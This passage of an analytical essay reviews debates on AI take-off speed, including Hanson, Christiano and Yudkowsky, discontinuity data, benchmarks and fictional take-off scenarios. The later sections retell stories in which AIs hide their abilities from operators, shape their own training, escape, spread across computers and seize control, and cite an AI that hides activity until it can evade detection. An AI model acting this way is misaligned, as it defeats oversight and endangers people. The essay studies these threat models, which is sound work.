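Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that a short lead might be enough. If emulated researchers think a thousand times faster than people, one month gives them 83 years of thought. A project could also build a workforce with the same aims by copying a few loyal experts millions of times. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

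He also thought Shulman and Yudkowsky were neglecting opportunity cost, because a company that uses emulations for its own research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Shulman answered that the only company that knew how to make cheap emulations would get a far higher return from research than anyone else, and that selling them could reveal the secret.

AI companies face a similar choice when they divide their hardware between customers and their own experiments. Hanson's point is strong while human researchers still determine the speed of progress, but the case for keeping the best systems in-house gets stronger as those systems do more of the research.

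### Analogies and causal models

These disagreements stemmed from a dispute about evidence. Hanson thought it far too easy to invent theories about the distant future. He wanted to use ideas that economists had already tested on nearer cases, such as their models of innovation and growth.

Yudkowsky wanted to reason from causes. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for something that has never happened. He thought the closest precedents for self-improving AI were the first self-copying molecule and the human mind, both of which would have looked absurd to anyone extrapolating earlier trends. His 2013 paper discusses the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may fail once the behaviour behind it changes.

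Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the designing process matter most, the great accelerations should coincide with them. But farming seemed to have led to writing, not the other way round, and scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was about the growth of knowledge, which population and output measure poorly, and that it had too many unknowns to give such predictions. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because a theory too loose to explain past accelerations can hardly show that a soft take-off is unlikely.

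Hanson's evidence is thin, because three growth modes provide only two transitions. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of it.

Even if Hanson was right about locality, ordinary people might still lose control. Yudkowsky argued that AIs could trade each other improvements that no biological brain could use, and then exclude humans from the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those rights. His argument depends on AIs being unable to invent rules that protect their own property but not that of humans.

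### The AI industry as a test

In 2025 and 2026 a few companies led the field, each spending billions of dollars. They looked little like the small, insightful team Yudkowsky had in mind, and the field was more concentrated than Hanson's large community of developers. Neither man foresaw the technique behind the leading models, which are neural networks trained on text and other data. Asked whether he was using neural networks, Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not", because he said their makers don't understand how they work. Hanson's emulations haven't arrived, and the leading models don't learn from facts entered by hand, as people did for Cyc.

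Hanson has been mostly right about locality so far. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, and rival companies built on it. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In late 2026, the leaders' closest rivals are still only months behind, and the best open-weight models follow them. These gaps are within the lead of about a year that Hanson allowed his emulation project.

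One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting locality has also failed. He argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned, because even two systems with identical code would each form their own concept of an apple. In 2008, he noted, nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI. Developers now routinely download a trained model and adapt it. They can also use distillation, training one model on another's answers. Distillation works between different designs because the answers are in ordinary language, so a rival can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its code.

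Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how general AI would be. He thought an AI with humanlike skill in biology research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs, and he took Hanson to expect specialised AIs that traded skills. Today a single language model can write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions.

The evidence on content is mixed. Language models absorb enormous amounts of it, and companies use similar architectures, as Hanson's view suggests. But the models acquire it through a general learning method, which fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the ability to learn many things. He later cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, which became stronger than any human at the board game Go within days by playing against itself, without studying human games. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the example is most relevant to fields such as mathematics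 and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also said that if programmers with only partial insight pushed an AI smoothly to average human ability, he would count this as a hit against his theory "to some degree". Language models have come a long way by roughly this route, with most of the improvement coming from human work and hardware. His theory more firmly ruled out an AI that kept improving smoothly past the level of very intelligent humans without gaining insight into its own workings or setting off an explosion. This prediction has not been fully tested, because AI has only recently begun to do a substantial share of AI research.

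Nearly all the evidence on leaks comes from a period when people did most of the research. Leaks can limit a lead only if they are fast compared with the improvement loop. If a rival needs four months to copy an advance and the leader produces a better system every four months, the rival is one generation behind. If the generation time falls to a week, the same delay puts the rival about 17 generations behind. Rivals with their own improvement loops might stay closer, but a company could also keep its best model for internal use, so nobody outside could train on its answers. Leaked ideas also don't provide chips, so a firm with much more compute could stay ahead even if everyone knew its methods.

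### Their positions since 2023

Hanson still reasons from growth modes. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he says the most likely cause of the next transition is an economy dominated by AI, perhaps in the form of emulations. He adds that another, even faster mode might follow within a year or two. Judging by past transitions, he expects the next one to last roughly a decade, which he thinks is long enough for standard testing of big computer systems to reveal any problems with AI's aims. But one company could change much faster than the world economy during that decade, so his estimate doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument about a single system.

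In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, Hanson also said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources elsewhere in the meantime. Waiting is useful only if take-off is slow or visible enough to leave time to act on what people learn. *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis* is by an opponent who wanted to extend the 2008 debate. He found Hanson's position hard to attack because so many separate claims and studies support it.

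Yudkowsky has changed his argument more. He now thinks ordinary human research might be enough for a dangerous leap, so his case depends less on recursion than it did in 2008. In 2008 he wanted careful researchers to build the first superintelligence and design its aims to be safe, but in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

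## The Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on jumps in progress

Hanson argued for gradual change mainly from economic history and from emulated brains, which nobody has built. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" makes an argument that applies better to neural networks. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he argued, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He expects progress to become very fast, but without a sudden jump in AI's impact from minor to overwhelming.

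Yudkowsky worked through the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it in an online chat that ran past midnight.

### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's argument is economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to that weaker system and to the one before it.

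Likewise, Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to arrive before AI that is great at it. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so his "slow" take-off can still end in an explosion. But he thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and at that stage its abilities might take a year to double. An AI that doubled its abilities every ten seconds would arrive too late to be the first to overtake them.

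Christiano expects sudden jumps mostly where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, looked like a leap because a large laboratory had moved into a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He thought such a leap couldn't easily happen in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, because its companies would have found the easy gains. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research.

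Christiano doesn't rule out a sudden take-off. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, reports that he gave it about one chance in three. In the chat, he thought a hard take-off very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. A ban on automated research could therefore cause a jump if governments lifted it after AI had become much more capable.

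### From better technology to bigger effects

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. An earlier system might contain 95 per cent of the technology and have far less than 10 per cent of the impact. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also cited chimpanzees again, an example he often used, because their brains share most of the human brain's design but they have not come close to reaching the Moon.

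Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make their descendants far better at both. Alexander compares this to a company with brilliant products that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales rise suddenly once it does. AI companies, by contrast, are constantly trying to make their systems more useful, so there shouldn't be such large, easy gains left for them to find.

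Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't selecting for general intelligence either, yet a small change to an ape's brain brought ability in a huge range of fields. AI developers may find a similar change. This shows that a jump is possible, but Christiano's point about selection is a good reason to think it less likely in AI than in evolution. Alexander also put the two histories on the same scale, though he admitted that the comparison is very forced. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A one-year transition would be too quick for Christiano's test of world output, but much slower than a take-off of hours.

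Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would recognize the right project to fund. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone else working on transportation, and he thought the decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype on the margins of a rich industry. So far, Christiano's view has held up better, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, the technology in which AI companies have invested the most.

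### Thresholds

A small gain in ability can also change an AI's best strategy. Yudkowsky imagines a hostile AI that can hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators. It would wait, because they would probably catch it if it acted, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would go ahead. The operators would see no difference between the two until it was too late, even if ability had risen smoothly.

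Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement has a threshold too, and repeats his comparison with a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently on either side of the critical point. Alexander finds this confusing, because discoveries don't disappear the way neutrons do. He imagines an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his own brain. If Musk needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point, he keeps that point while he looks for the next. Whether his intelligence takes off depends, as in Good's argument, on whether later points come faster or slower.

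Alexander also doubts there is a wide gap between AI that barely helps with research and AI that can do all of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. An AI as capable as those interns would already speed up research. Yudkowsky would have to show that developers will skip this stage or pass through it in days, and the chat contains little evidence for either.

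### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky's best objection is that people looking back can nearly always find some quantity that rose smoothly, but it may not be one that anybody cared about or could have used to predict what happened. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

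People who commented on the 2021 exchange debated the example of OpenAI's GPT models, which mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that nobody can tell from a model's perplexity score what it will be able to do. GPT-3 turned out to have abilities that nobody had predicted from the trend.

Christiano responded that Yudkowsky should name a better measure. If perplexity was too remote from real life, Christiano was happy to predict gradual change in revenue, in the number of jobs AI does, or in any benchmark already in use. His demand is fair, since predictions of sudden change need a measure as much as predictions of gradual change do.

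Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI out of most of the economy, so he thought the world might end before most people could buy a self-driving car. Until then, the future he predicted would look much like the one Christiano predicted. Christiano objected that if their predictions were so similar, Yudkowsky couldn't treat every impressive AI system as a victory for his theory.

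Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would quickly bring in under $10 million a year and that this figure would then double annually, which would put it below $160 million after four years. By late 2025 Claude Code, a single rival product, was earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year. He also expected competitors to reduce the lead of the chip designer Nvidia, which instead became the world's most valuable company. He underestimated both how fast revenue could grow and how long a leader can stay ahead in a crowded market. But Yudkowsky gets little credit for this, because he had said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

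### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) helps check how unusual jumps are by measuring each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

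The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. In 15 of them, they found a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 of those, at least one such jump was a clear break with the earlier trend, and ten events caused all the clear breaks. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this selection, only about one new data point in 70 was a clear jump of that size.

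Christiano can find support in the kinds of trend that jumped. Of the 16 trends that tracked some feature of a product, such as its size, 11 had a jump of over a century's progress, compared with none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. He would expect this if people work hardest on what they really want, though six trends are very few.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. They raised the energy released per pound of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Energy per dollar doesn't reflect that one aircraft could now destroy a city, though it sounds closer to what an army wants.

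The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. For image recognition, the researchers tested AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, but they had only two earlier years of data for comparison. Ten years is also a very demanding standard in AI. A laboratory that suddenly got three years ahead of the trend could have an alarming advantage over everyone else, but its lead would be too small to count as a jump in this survey.

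### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men eventually found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano wrote that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard take-off from 30 to 50 per cent.

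In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, anyone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one on this evidence alone. Had no AI reached gold, they should have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano warned that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable to update less.

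The result is better evidence of how soon AI would become good at mathematics than of whether it would improve in jumps. Weaker systems had come first. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Google's systems solved four problems in 2024, enough for silver. People had to translate those problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some. The 2025 models worked without tools or internet access.

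Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that luck played a part. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With slightly different problems, the models might have missed gold. Christiano had also said in advance that the bet was a poor test of his main idea, because few people had been investing in automated mathematics. His forecast was too low, but the progress from silver to gold seems to fit his theory better than Yudkowsky's.

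### A jump or a slope?

The Remote Labor Index is a better test in one respect, because it measures work that people pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent.

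Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026) gave 16.1 per cent at the time in *Import AI 464*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

The scores for October, July and November can support either side. The first interval is about eight months and the second about four:

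| Measure of progress | October to July | July to November |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| Months for the score to double | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Elo points gained per month | 43 | 57 |

Progress became almost four times as fast when measured in percentage points, accelerated modestly on the Elo scale, applied here to the odds of matching the human professional, and kept the same pace when measured in doublings. No single measure is the correct one. A freelancer worried about losing work might care most about percentage points. The steady doubling can't last, because at that pace the score would pass 100 per cent in about four more months.

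The answer also depends on how often people check. Someone who checked only in October 2025 and November 2026 would see a single enormous rise, while checking every Fable release would show the score go from 15.8 to 17.9 per cent with version 5.1 and then more than double with version 5.2. With three points a few months apart, the series looks like a smooth exponential curve.

By AI Impacts' method, the November result was roughly 11 months ahead of the earlier linear trend. If the score had kept rising by 1.7 points a month after July, it would have reached about 22 per cent, 19 points below the actual result. If the expected curve is exponential, there is no jump. Eleven months is a long time in this industry, but it is far short of the survey's ten-year threshold.

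The curve is less certain than it looks because the counts are small. If the best agent in October 2025 had completed ten projects instead of six, the early doubling time would have been about four months, and progress would seem to have sped up since.

Some of the rise from earlier scores also came from better equipment. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their work. It allowed Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project and the other models $50. The choice of judge can matter even more. An automated judge that the center tried gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.3 per cent.

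A pass-or-fail score can also make steady improvement look abrupt. In one project, the client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but it failed because the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. If many projects are this close to passing, a small further improvement could turn a large number of failures into passes. Mazeika and colleagues included Elo ratings to detect gains that the success rate would miss. Christiano could cite those ratings as evidence of steady improvement. Yudkowsky could reply that clients don't pay for Elo points, and that nobody knew from the ratings which model would suddenly be able to do two-fifths of the projects.

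### What the economy has done

None of this is visible in world output. In 2021 Christiano put its normal growth at 3 to 4 per cent a year, and it stayed in that range every year from 2022 to 2025. For output to double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year.

Part of the reason is that a score of 41 per cent doesn't mean AI can do 41 per cent of remote jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, the index leaves out work that requires talking to people, which is a large part of most jobs. Companies also need time to reorganise around a new tool, and Fable 5.2 is only weeks old.

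Flat growth fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but it doesn't yet contradict Christiano, who expects AI to become very useful before the economy speeds up. The longer AI improves without speeding up growth, the weaker Christiano's position looks. In the 2021 chat, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own.

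## Take-off step by step in stories by Tegmark, Gwern, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Tegmark, Gwern, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote stories that give a timetable for take-off, which Christiano and Yudkowsky did not do when they argued about curves and thresholds. They wrote these stories to make a case about AI, so it is fair to ask which steps make the take-off fast, whether anything known at the time supported those steps, and how plausible they look at the end of 2026.

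### Tegmark's Prometheus

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with "The Tale of the Omega Team", and Nautilus published an excerpt under the title *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a secret team inside an AI company. Good's argument persuaded them to train their AI, Prometheus, to excel at programming AI systems, and they expect it to teach itself everything else later. They launch it at 9 a.m. on a Friday, on a private computer cluster with no internet connection.

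| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 10 a.m. | Prometheus finishes version 2.0, which is slightly better but still below human level |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks |
| Friday night | The Omegas put Prometheus to work earning money online |
| Sunday night | They watch its first animated film |
| Three months after their film site opens | The site earns over $100 million a day |
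| Two years | Their engineers make better computer hardware than the world has ever known |
| Later | An alliance of their companies takes over the role of national governments |

The first redesign takes an hour, and the next three take four hours, or 80 minutes each on average. If version 10.0 is ready by 8 p.m., the last five average 72 minutes each. The time per redesign therefore hardly changes during the day, so the acceleration the Omegas notice must come from bigger gains in each version. Version 10.0 can do about half the types of task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

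At first Prometheus is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI, but it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish a drink. Even at a thousand person-years per hour, it would match about two million people working at once. This is similar to GovAI's estimate that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. But all of Prometheus's work has to run on one cluster, and Tegmark doesn't explain how it trains and tests each new version there within an hour. Extra researchers don't provide extra compute for experiments, which is one reason an improvement cycle may have a minimum length.

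In 2017 Tegmark had some real research to build on. Google researchers had used one neural network to design others, though this took hundreds of processors several weeks and produced only small networks. An AI that could do nearly all of an AI researcher's programming was still fiction. It looks much less fanciful now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and Tegmark guessed well in having the Omegas concentrate on programming. The story's timetable has held up less well. Anthropic released two new versions of Claude Fable in the roughly four months to November 2026. Version numbers are arbitrary, but two months per version is about 1,200 times as long as Prometheus needs.

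AI has gained the abilities used in the money-making step, but over years and in products from several competing companies. Language models can now transcribe audio, classify images and describe web pages, which are all jobs on Mechanical Turk. Claude Fable 5.2 also completes about two-fifths of the much harder freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Omegas double their money every eight hours because nobody else has a comparable AI. If rivals had one, they would bid down the price of the same jobs.

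Prometheus's intelligence explodes on the first day, but its influence spreads over years. The Omegas fear it will escape, so they refuse to give it robots. Instead, it writes research reports, and human engineers have to read them and build what they describe. The pace then depends on how quickly people can learn. The take-off is therefore hard in terms of ability, but its effects on the world arrive gradually enough for people to notice a technology boom. They don't know that a single team is behind the boom, so it gives them little useful warning.

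### Gwern's Clippy

Gwern Branwen set himself a stricter task than Tegmark in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which he introduces as an attempt to imagine a hard take-off using only effects that researchers had already seen in neural networks. The story's headings run from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month to "1 Century". The headings after "1 Month" have no text under them, because the AI has taken control of the Earth by then.

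In Gwern's story, a researcher at the company MoogleBook reruns an experiment to satisfy a reviewer. His program, HQU, produces many candidate learning programs, tests them on games and other tasks, and gives more compute to those that do best. In the section "1 Hour", HQU makes "a subtly better choice than usual", and the gains compound. Gwern offers several possible causes, including a single well-chosen number, a deeper network, and an old idea that people gave up on too early. The improvement may also have no single cause beyond avoiding many small mistakes.

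Compounding can turn a small advantage into a large one. If one program improves by 1 per cent a round and another by 1.5 per cent, the second will be about 140 times as good after 1,000 rounds. This works only if the gains don't shrink, which is the premise Good also needed.

At 3 a.m. on the first night, HQU suddenly learns to solve a whole class of problems in a new way. Gwern based this on grokking, which OpenAI researchers had reported a few months earlier. They trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles, and some memorised the examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly began getting those right too. In the story nobody is watching, and the graphs would have shown only a small bump anyway. If a program goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one task out of a thousand, its average score rises by a tenth of a percentage point. This illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that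 a smooth measure can hide the change that matters.

HQU now understands that it is an agent in a world. Researchers had expected this to require a model at least 100 times larger. HQU starts to identify with Clippy, a fictional AI it has read about, and the rest of the plot depends on its escape.

During the next week, Clippy's compute grows much faster than its intelligence. Each tenfold increase in compute gives it about 200 Elo points in tasks that depend on searching through possibilities, so 100 times as much compute gives it 400 points, enough to beat its former self about 91 per cent of the time. By the end of the week it has used 100,000 times as much compute as HQU and 1,000 times as much as the largest earlier AI projects.

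In the story, compute for the largest projects had been doubling every 18 months. A thousandfold increase would normally have taken about 15 years, so by AI Impacts' method it is a 15-year jump. Epoch AI has estimated that compute in the largest real training runs grew faster, by four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes four to five years.

Gwern's narrator calls Clippy2, the successor that Clippy trains, about "7× smarter", because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is roughly 7. The base-10 logarithm is 3, so the figure is a poor measure of intelligence. But the example shows that a hard take-off doesn't require increasing returns. Even if ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, as in Vinge's pessimistic rule for software, it can rise abruptly when compute grows 100,000-fold in a week.

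| Step that carries the speed | Basis in 2022 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A search program invents better learning methods | Google's AutoML-Zero had rediscovered simple neural networks from basic mathematical operations | AI contributes to AI research, but the leading models come from large, planned training runs |
| A network suddenly masters a class of tasks | Grokking in small networks | The leading models did not emerge from a sudden change in a small experiment |
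| Compute grows 100,000-fold in a week | Invented, though malicious programs had spread around the world in minutes | A prototype exists of an AI program that spreads between computers |
| A better training method turns decades of training into days | Invented | Training methods have improved, but not a thousandfold in a week |

University and industry researchers built the prototype in the third row, and Clark writes in *Import AI 467* that it runs its AI models on the hardware of the machines it reaches. The prototype shows that one ingredient of the take-off stories is feasible, but not that a program could become more intelligent by spreading this way.

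The fourth step is the story's main piece of self-improvement, and without it Clippy2 would arrive far too late. A modest real example came in March 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. With the same training compute, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor performed better. Cutting twenty years of training to a week would require a roughly thousandfold speed-up.

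### What readers objected to

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* links to many research papers. In the LessWrong discussion of the story, a reader who already knew many of them couldn't work out a structure for HQU that fitted everything in the text. An evolutionary search needs a huge number of trials, and he couldn't tell whether one program remembers all its tasks or the search keeps discarding programs and starting again. Gwern writes that HQU copies what it has learned into the next round, but readers still need to know what survives the search, because gains can compound only if each round keeps something from the last.

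Another reader called the links a "Gish gallop", a flood of arguments too numerous to answer. Others objected that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments for a conclusion, while Gwern's links support successive steps of one story. They were right about the term, but a story can be unlikely even when each step is well supported. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11 per cent. Gwern could answer that he described just one of many possible routes and that Clippy needs only one to work.

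Readers also disagreed about whether one of Gwern's links supported his claim that HQU learns to search ahead inside its own network. Gwern had cited MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but a critic pointed out that its designers had built the search in by hand. The reader who had been puzzled by HQU replied that MuZero trains its network to predict the results of that search, so the network might learn to do some searching itself. The critic said this showed only that such learning was possible, and asked for a network that could beat people at Go without the added search. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that played chess at grandmaster level without explicit search. This makes Gwern's claim more plausible, though the result came later and concerned a different game.

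Gwern said he wanted readers to dismiss the story as technobabble at first and then discover from the links how much of it was real. He considered printing it twice, first without the links and then with them. The links are a reasonable defence of the story as a way to loosen people's assumptions, but a weaker defence of it as a forecast, because a paper about a small network doesn't show that the same effect will appear in a large one at the moment the plot requires it.

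Another criticism was that HQU implausibly has no competitors. If one general-purpose program can find all these opportunities, thousands of specialised programs should have found and used many of them already. This resembles Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first. Defenders replied that general systems often beat specialised ones, as language models had begun to do. But one defender agreed that it was odd for a single engineer to train such a system when nobody else had anything similar.

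In Gwern's story, a more powerful government AI, about 100 times the size of HQU, tries to respond but is too slow because people have to check its work at every stage. A treaty also requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about five times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Developers have since trained many models above the treaty's threshold without a take-off like Clippy's. This doesn't refute the story, because HQU needed luck as well as compute, but it suggests that such luck is rare.

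The most important technical dispute was about hardware. A reader who had programmed supercomputers thought that an AI spread across many cloud computers would run at least 100,000 times slower than it had on MoogleBook's cluster, because the machines would take so long to exchange data. That would cancel the 100,000-fold gain in compute and prevent a take-off. Gwern replied that volunteers had trained small models over the internet with only about a fivefold slowdown, which would leave Clippy with a 20,000-fold gain.

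Later evidence supports Gwern on training across distant sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model with ten billion parameters on computers on three continents, and kept the chips busy most of the time. Those computers were powerful data-centre machines with good connections, while the billion devices in the story include ordinary phones. The penalty would therefore probably be well above five, though nobody has shown that it would reach 100,000.

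Several readers thought Gwern had skipped over the physical obstacles. One asked how an AI that controlled the internet would build anything new without factories or workers. Another accepted that Clippy might defeat humanity but expected it then to spend years rebuilding mines, power stations and chip production with whatever robots already existed. Gwern answered that running some computers takes much less electricity than running a civilisation. That would help Clippy survive, but it would still need replacement parts. Its abilities could still grow within a week, but its expansion afterwards might take years instead of the month Gwern allows.

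### Sable and the successor it fears

Of the three stories, Yudkowsky's own depends least on rapid self-improvement. He wrote it with Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a company called Galvanic spends eight months training an AI named Sable. It then runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person would need at least 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that run.

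Within an hour, Sable develops new ways of thinking that its safety training doesn't cover. It proves a few modest theorems and hides the fact that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It also influences what Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce. The plot then follows Sable's concealment and escape, and a secret copy starts running on 2,000 chips. At the same speed per chip, that copy needs 67 days to do as much thinking as Sable did in one night.

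By this point, Sable has improved its methods of thinking, and Galvanic has unknowingly made the improvements permanent. Sable then considers three ways to become more intelligent. It could train itself further, replace its slowest mental processes with efficient code, or learn enough about intelligence to design a better mind. Yudkowsky and Soares call these routes "very plausible" and say the story would soon end if any of them worked, but they choose to make self-improvement hard.

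For the next three years, Sable's advantage comes mostly from running as many copies at high speed, being installed and trusted in companies, and gathering money and allies. It can make smaller and faster versions of itself, and it builds one assistant that is better than itself at biomedicine. It also secretly slows down rival AI companies. It causes a plague that leaves people dependent on its help, and people are already dying out when it finally understands all its own thought processes. Only then can it rewrite itself without changing its aims, and it does so repeatedly until it is a superintelligence.

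In this story, recursive self-improvement explains how Sable becomes a superintelligence but not how it defeats humanity. The three years before the breakthrough are too long for a hard take-off, though the final burst seems to be very quick. The delay shows that Yudkowsky thinks his conclusion holds even if self-improvement is slow, not that he now expects it to be slow.

Sable hesitates to train a more intelligent version of itself because that version might want different things. The risk accumulates with every generation. If each of Chalmers's 49 generations had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the previous one's aims, the chance that all of them did would be 61 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance each time, it would be only 8 per cent.

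Salib (2026) makes this a general argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering self-improvement. He expects such an AI to avoid it unless the AI can improve itself without recognising the danger, or has learned how to give a successor the same aims.

This could slow a take-off only if the AI were in charge of its own development. At present, AI companies decide when to build the next model, whatever the current one's aims. Competition could also overcome an AI's caution. Sable creates its risky biomedical assistant because it thinks waiting for people to build a rival would be more dangerous. And some improvements, such as faster code or better tools, might make an AI more capable without much risk to its aims.

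### How much of Sable is invented

Yudkowsky and Soares make it easy to separate fact from fiction, because every event with a date in the Sable story really happened. They say that only the ending is a prediction. Sable's speed depends mainly on these steps:

- Sable gets better answers by thinking for longer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had shown this in late 2024, and it is now an ordinary feature of leading models.
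- It reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. Researchers had reported early experiments with this by late 2024.
- It becomes more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once, as a single mind with shared memories. The authors invented this.
- It eventually understands its own workings completely. This was also invented, and nobody yet understands a large neural network that well.
- Once superintelligent, it needs about a week of experiments to replace living cells' protein-making machinery with something better. DeepMind's AlphaFold had made it much easier to predict the shapes of proteins, but the rest was invented.

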